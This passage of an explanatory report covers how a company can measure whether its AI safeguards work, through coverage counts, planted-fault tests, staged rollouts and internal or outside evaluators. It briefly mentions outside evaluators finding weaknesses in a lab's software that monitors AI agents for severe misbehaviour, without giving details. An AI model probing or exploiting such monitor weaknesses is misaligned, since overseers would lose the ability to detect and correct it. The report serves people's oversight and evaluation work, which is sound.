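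The default takes a lot of work at first but little afterwards. In the second year, it takes only 1,500 hours, and it would take little more if the company grew to 400 teams. The gate takes almost as much work in later years as in the first, because each major release needs new tests, and its burden on product teams would double if the number of teams doubled. The gate is also the rule teams are most likely to resent, so the company should look hardest for ways to shorten those 40 hours, such as better shared prompts.

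Expert time is the scarcest resource. If the company sent all 200 features to experts, the reviews would take 12,000 hours and require about seven full-time experts. Spreading the same 1,200 hours evenly across the features would look fairer but probably be less safe, because each feature would get only six hours. That might be enough to read a report but not to judge a chatbot's advice about medication.

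The weak point is deciding which features need experts. Suppose 25 features give risky advice, but five of their teams answer the questions wrongly and those features are missed. Checking 20 of the remaining 180 features at random has only about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. The gateway already logs what people ask each feature, and searching that log for questions about symptoms, debts or court dates could help the experts find a writing tool that has started to give medical advice. The company would need to limit who can read these private conversations.

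## How can a company tell whether a safeguard works?

A company that has built a gateway, a release gate and an expert review still has to find out whether they prevent harm. It can use six measures, listed here roughly from least to most informative: training completed, documents filed, coverage, the number and age of exceptions, the share of planted faults that the safeguard catches, and the rate of harm to users. Training records cost almost nothing to collect, while harm rates are slow and expensive to measure. A team under pressure can improve its results on any of the six without making its product safer.

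### Training and documents

A company learns very little from training completion rates, because a team with a deadline can click through the slides or share quiz answers and still reach 100 per cent. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness of responsible AI from the skill to practise it, and many of the studies they reviewed suggest that awareness can grow without skill. A company would learn more if, after the course, it gave people a feature with a known fault and counted how many found it.

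A filed test report shows a little more, because somebody had to name the feature and record a result. But a team can copy last year's report, choose prompts it knows the feature will pass, or fill in the template after launch. Deng and colleagues found that some practitioners worried documentation was turning into a compliance exercise, even where companies set performance targets for it.

That worry is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

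*Embedded Agency* (2019), following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four ways a measure can fail to track its goal. Two matter most for safeguards, the causal and the adversarial. In the causal case, the measure and the goal go together only because something else produces both. For example, careful teams write thorough reports and ship safer features, so a thorough report is a fair sign of care until the company requires one from every team. Hurried teams then write thorough reports too, but they still rush their work. In the adversarial case, people game the measure, for example by choosing easy test prompts.

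*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare. A report that nobody reads is an example of the weak form. It becomes an example of the strong form if writing it takes 20 hours that the team would have spent on testing.

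### Coverage and exceptions

Coverage is much more informative than a count of documents, but only if the company knows how many features it has. Suppose it reports that it has reviewed 180 of its 200 registered AI features, or 90 per cent. The security team then scans the company's code and model vendor bills and finds 300 features. Nobody had reviewed the extra 100, so coverage is 60 per cent. The team also compares review dates with release records and finds that 45 of the reviewed features have changed since their review, leaving 135 that still run in the form somebody checked.

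| What the company counts | Features | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, out of those registered | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Reviewed, out of those the scan found | 180 of 300 | 60% |
| Reviewed and unchanged since, out of those the scan found | 135 of 300 | 45% |

The 90 per cent figure in this example is accurate for the register, but the product teams decide what goes on the register. They could easily raise the figure to 100 per cent by deleting the 20 unreviewed entries. The list of features should therefore come from a source the teams don't fill in themselves, such as the gateway's logs, although a scan will miss some features too.

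The 45 per cent may be too low, because a trivial change, such as a new button colour, doesn't invalidate a review. If 30 of the 45 changes were trivial, current coverage would be 165 of 300, or 55 per cent. But somebody has to decide which changes are trivial, and a team that wants to avoid a second review will tend to think most are. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A company could do this with its release software by marking a review as expired whenever the feature switches to a new model or gains a new tool.

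Exceptions show where the company has knowingly left the safeguard out. Their age matters at least as much as their number. Thirty exceptions that all expire within a month are probably less worrying than ten that have been open for two years. A team can make its exceptions look newer by closing an old one and opening another the next day, or reduce their number by getting a single exception for a whole product line. Adding up the days each feature has spent without the safeguard, across all renewals, would correct for both. It wouldn't catch a team that skips the safeguard without requesting an exception, so a sudden fall in exceptions is worth checking against coverage.

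### Planted faults

A company can test a filter or a review by planting faults and counting how many it catches. For example, someone can send dangerous requests through the filter, or slip features with known problems into the review queue.

A safeguard can catch every planted fault in a test by luck. If its true miss rate is 5 per cent, it has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of catching all 60 planted faults. So after 60 tests without a miss, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true miss rate is below about 5 per cent. If 10,000 dangerous requests reach the filter in a year, as many as 500 could still get through. A single miss in the 60 tests would raise the limit on the miss rate to nearly 8 per cent.

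For a quick estimate, divide three by the number of tests:

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. Sixty English prompts provide almost no evidence of how well a filter works in Portuguese, and sixty rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to sixty. A product team that learns the planted cases can write a filter rule for each, and a manager who wants a good score can ask for easy cases. A filter that blocks everything would also score 60 out of 60, so the tester should include harmless requests and count how many the filter wrongly blocks.

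People from outside the company can plant the faults. A researcher from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour and found weaknesses in it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Harm rates

The rate of harm to users is the measure closest to what the company cares about, but it is also one of the easiest to distort. A team can hide the button for reporting a bad answer, classify complaints as misunderstandings, or define harm so narrowly that little qualifies. In 2004, Microsoft's reviewers rechecked bugs that teams had relabelled as harmless to guard against a similar problem.

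Reported harm can rise even when a safeguard works. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people a year and 5 per cent of them report it, so the company hears of 50 cases. The company then halves the number of people harmed and makes reporting easier, so 20 per cent of the remaining 500 report it, and reported cases double to 100. Having independent staff read a random sample of conversations avoids this problem, but measuring rare harms requires an enormous sample.

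Security researchers face the same ambiguity. Project Glasswing gave selected firms AI tools for security work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines whether changes in the flaws those firms disclosed reflect better security or only more reports. The study compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms over 12 months and analyzes different types of flaw separately. A Glasswing firm may disclose five times as many flaws as a large Chinese one, so the study compares proportional growth, counting a rise from 100 flaws to 150 the same as a rise from 20 to 30.

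### Rolling out a rule in stages

Even an accurately measured fall in harm doesn't show that the rule caused it, because the company may have switched to a better model in the same month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 case study, follows a software company with several hundred engineers for two years around a company-wide "2×" mandate linked to AI coding tools. New AI models came out during the same period, so their effects are hard to separate from the mandate's. When a rule reaches every team at once, researchers can compare the company only with its own past.

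A company can avoid this by introducing the rule in stages. With 200 teams, it could randomly assign them to four groups of 50 and start a new group every three months. In the first three months, 50 teams have the rule and the other 150 provide the comparison. Every team gets the rule within a year, which is easier to defend than withholding it permanently, and the central team may not be able to train more than 50 teams at a time. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) describes a similar design for changes to how companies release software. The design typically includes 8 to 12 weeks of measurements before the change and, where feasible, matches teams that get the change with similar teams that don't.

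Choosing by lot who gets a safeguard first matters because people who volunteer for it differ from those who don't. When Meta offered engineers a new way of reviewing AI-generated code, it let teams opt in early, so *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports how many people adopted it and doesn't estimate its effect. But *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) treats the 30 heaviest and 30 lightest users of AI coding tools, out of 300 engineers, as a natural experiment, even though engineers who choose to use a tool heavily may have been faster to begin with. The study also compares engineers with their own earlier work, but its AI review tool was already active during the months it uses as the "pre-deployment" baseline.

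Google ran a much better test of something close to an internal coding rule. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a tool that checks whether code follows the company's recommended practices. In July 2023, Google switched it on for about half of its developers, chosen at random. The researchers checked that the two groups had similar seniority, programming languages and business units. They found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds of comments they needed. Coding became slightly faster. Google gave the tool to all its developers that October.

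This is good evidence that the tool didn't slow developers down, but not that their code improved, because the reported outcomes were about time and speed. A company that tests an AI safety rule needs to measure an outcome that the rule doesn't produce automatically. A rule that requires test reports, for example, will always succeed if the company measures success by counting test reports. The company could instead have independent testers attack a random sample of features from both groups, using prompts the teams haven't seen, without telling the testers which teams have the rule.

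Companies should also watch for side effects. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of automatic reminders about overdue code reviews in 147 repositories. *Accelerating overdue pull requests* (2023) reports that the reminders cut the time to finish a review by 60 per cent, but a reviewer can finish faster by reading less. Meta's researchers use the term "guardrail metric" for a measure that should not get worse. In a trial with 28,000 engineers, they recommended less busy colleagues as reviewers and checked whether reviews took longer. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that they didn't, but that engineers often ignored the top suggestion. Before introducing AI-written fixes to tens of thousands of engineers, Meta ran what *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) calls "safety trials", mainly to make sure that reviews wouldn't slow down.

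A company can also randomise the safeguard itself. Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) set up a trial at Meta to see whether they could get better-qualified reviewers to examine risky code changes more thoroughly.

Most companies have far fewer teams than Meta has engineers, which limits what they can detect. Suppose independent testers find serious faults in 40 per cent of features without the rule and 20 per cent of features with it. If the rule had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time with 100 teams in each group. With ten teams in each group, four features would be faulty without the rule and two with it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 63 per cent of the time.

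A rule's effect on rare harms is even harder to measure. If 2 per cent of features cause a serious incident each year and the rule halves that, the company should expect two incidents among 100 teams without the rule and one among 100 teams with it. It would need about 2,300 features in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. A staged rollout can therefore show whether a rule reduces common faults, but hardly any company could use one to show that a rule prevents rare, serious incidents.

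Teams also affect each other. If a team with the rule shares its test prompts with a team still waiting, both improve and the rule looks less useful than it is. If the central experts spend all their time on teams with the rule, the waiting teams get worse and the rule looks better than it is. The company can reduce this spillover by assigning whole divisions instead of single teams. But if the 200 teams belong to ten divisions, the company is then comparing only five divisions with five, because the 20 teams in each division share a vice president and their results are not independent.

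### Internal auditors or outside evaluators

Somebody other than the product team has to run the scans and plant the faults. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

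Internal auditors have more access than outside evaluators. They can read code and logs, and they hear about problems informally. The company decides how much outsiders see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including the non-profit lab Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, which is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

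Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

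The missing conversations matter because many safeguards are procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't show whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model, or what staff do after an alarm. Apollo, another of OpenAI's four assessors, has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that prompting a chatbot wouldn't reveal that staff had ignored an alarm.

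Outsiders are usually more independent, since an internal auditor's salary and promotion depend on the company. Having internal auditors report to a board committee instead of the head of product only partly solves this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces employee-like access for METR, states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, and Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so both avoid the main conflict of interest of SOC 2 auditors, who are paid by their clients.

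Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it was unusually frank about the compromises in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR objected to few of these cuts, partly to protect its working relationships. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. Some critics also question evaluators' independence because of close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.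 Curi (2026) reports attacks on several evaluators over these ties in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

Outside evaluation also takes a lot of skilled time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to OpenAI for four months, or two years of one person's work. The same effort spread over 200 ordinary features would come to about 17 hours each. The company's own engineers and lawyers also have to spend time on the evaluation, and every outsider with access to secrets adds to the risk of a leak.

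*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company review itself first and fix what it finds, which saves the outside reviewer time. The drawback is that the reviewer then sees the company only after those fixes. Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, but they may also stay quiet because they fear retaliation or have signed confidentiality agreements. The paper also points out that the large accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths, and it suggests hiring one of each.

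Insiders and outsiders can also divide the work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could therefore check the insiders' reasoning instead of starting from scratch.

A company with 200 AI features could have internal auditors maintain the list of features, the coverage figures and the record of exceptions. It could then pay an outside evaluator to retest 20 features chosen at random. The evaluator should write its own prompts, since Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria rather than only confirm the company's. At 17 hours each, the 20 retests would take 340 hours. Suppose the internal auditors report that 5 per cent of features fail,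 and the evaluator finds six failures among the 20. If the internal figure were right, a random sample of 20 would contain six or more failures only about once in 3,000 tries. The evaluator's prompts may be harder, so the company would next run them on the other 180 features.
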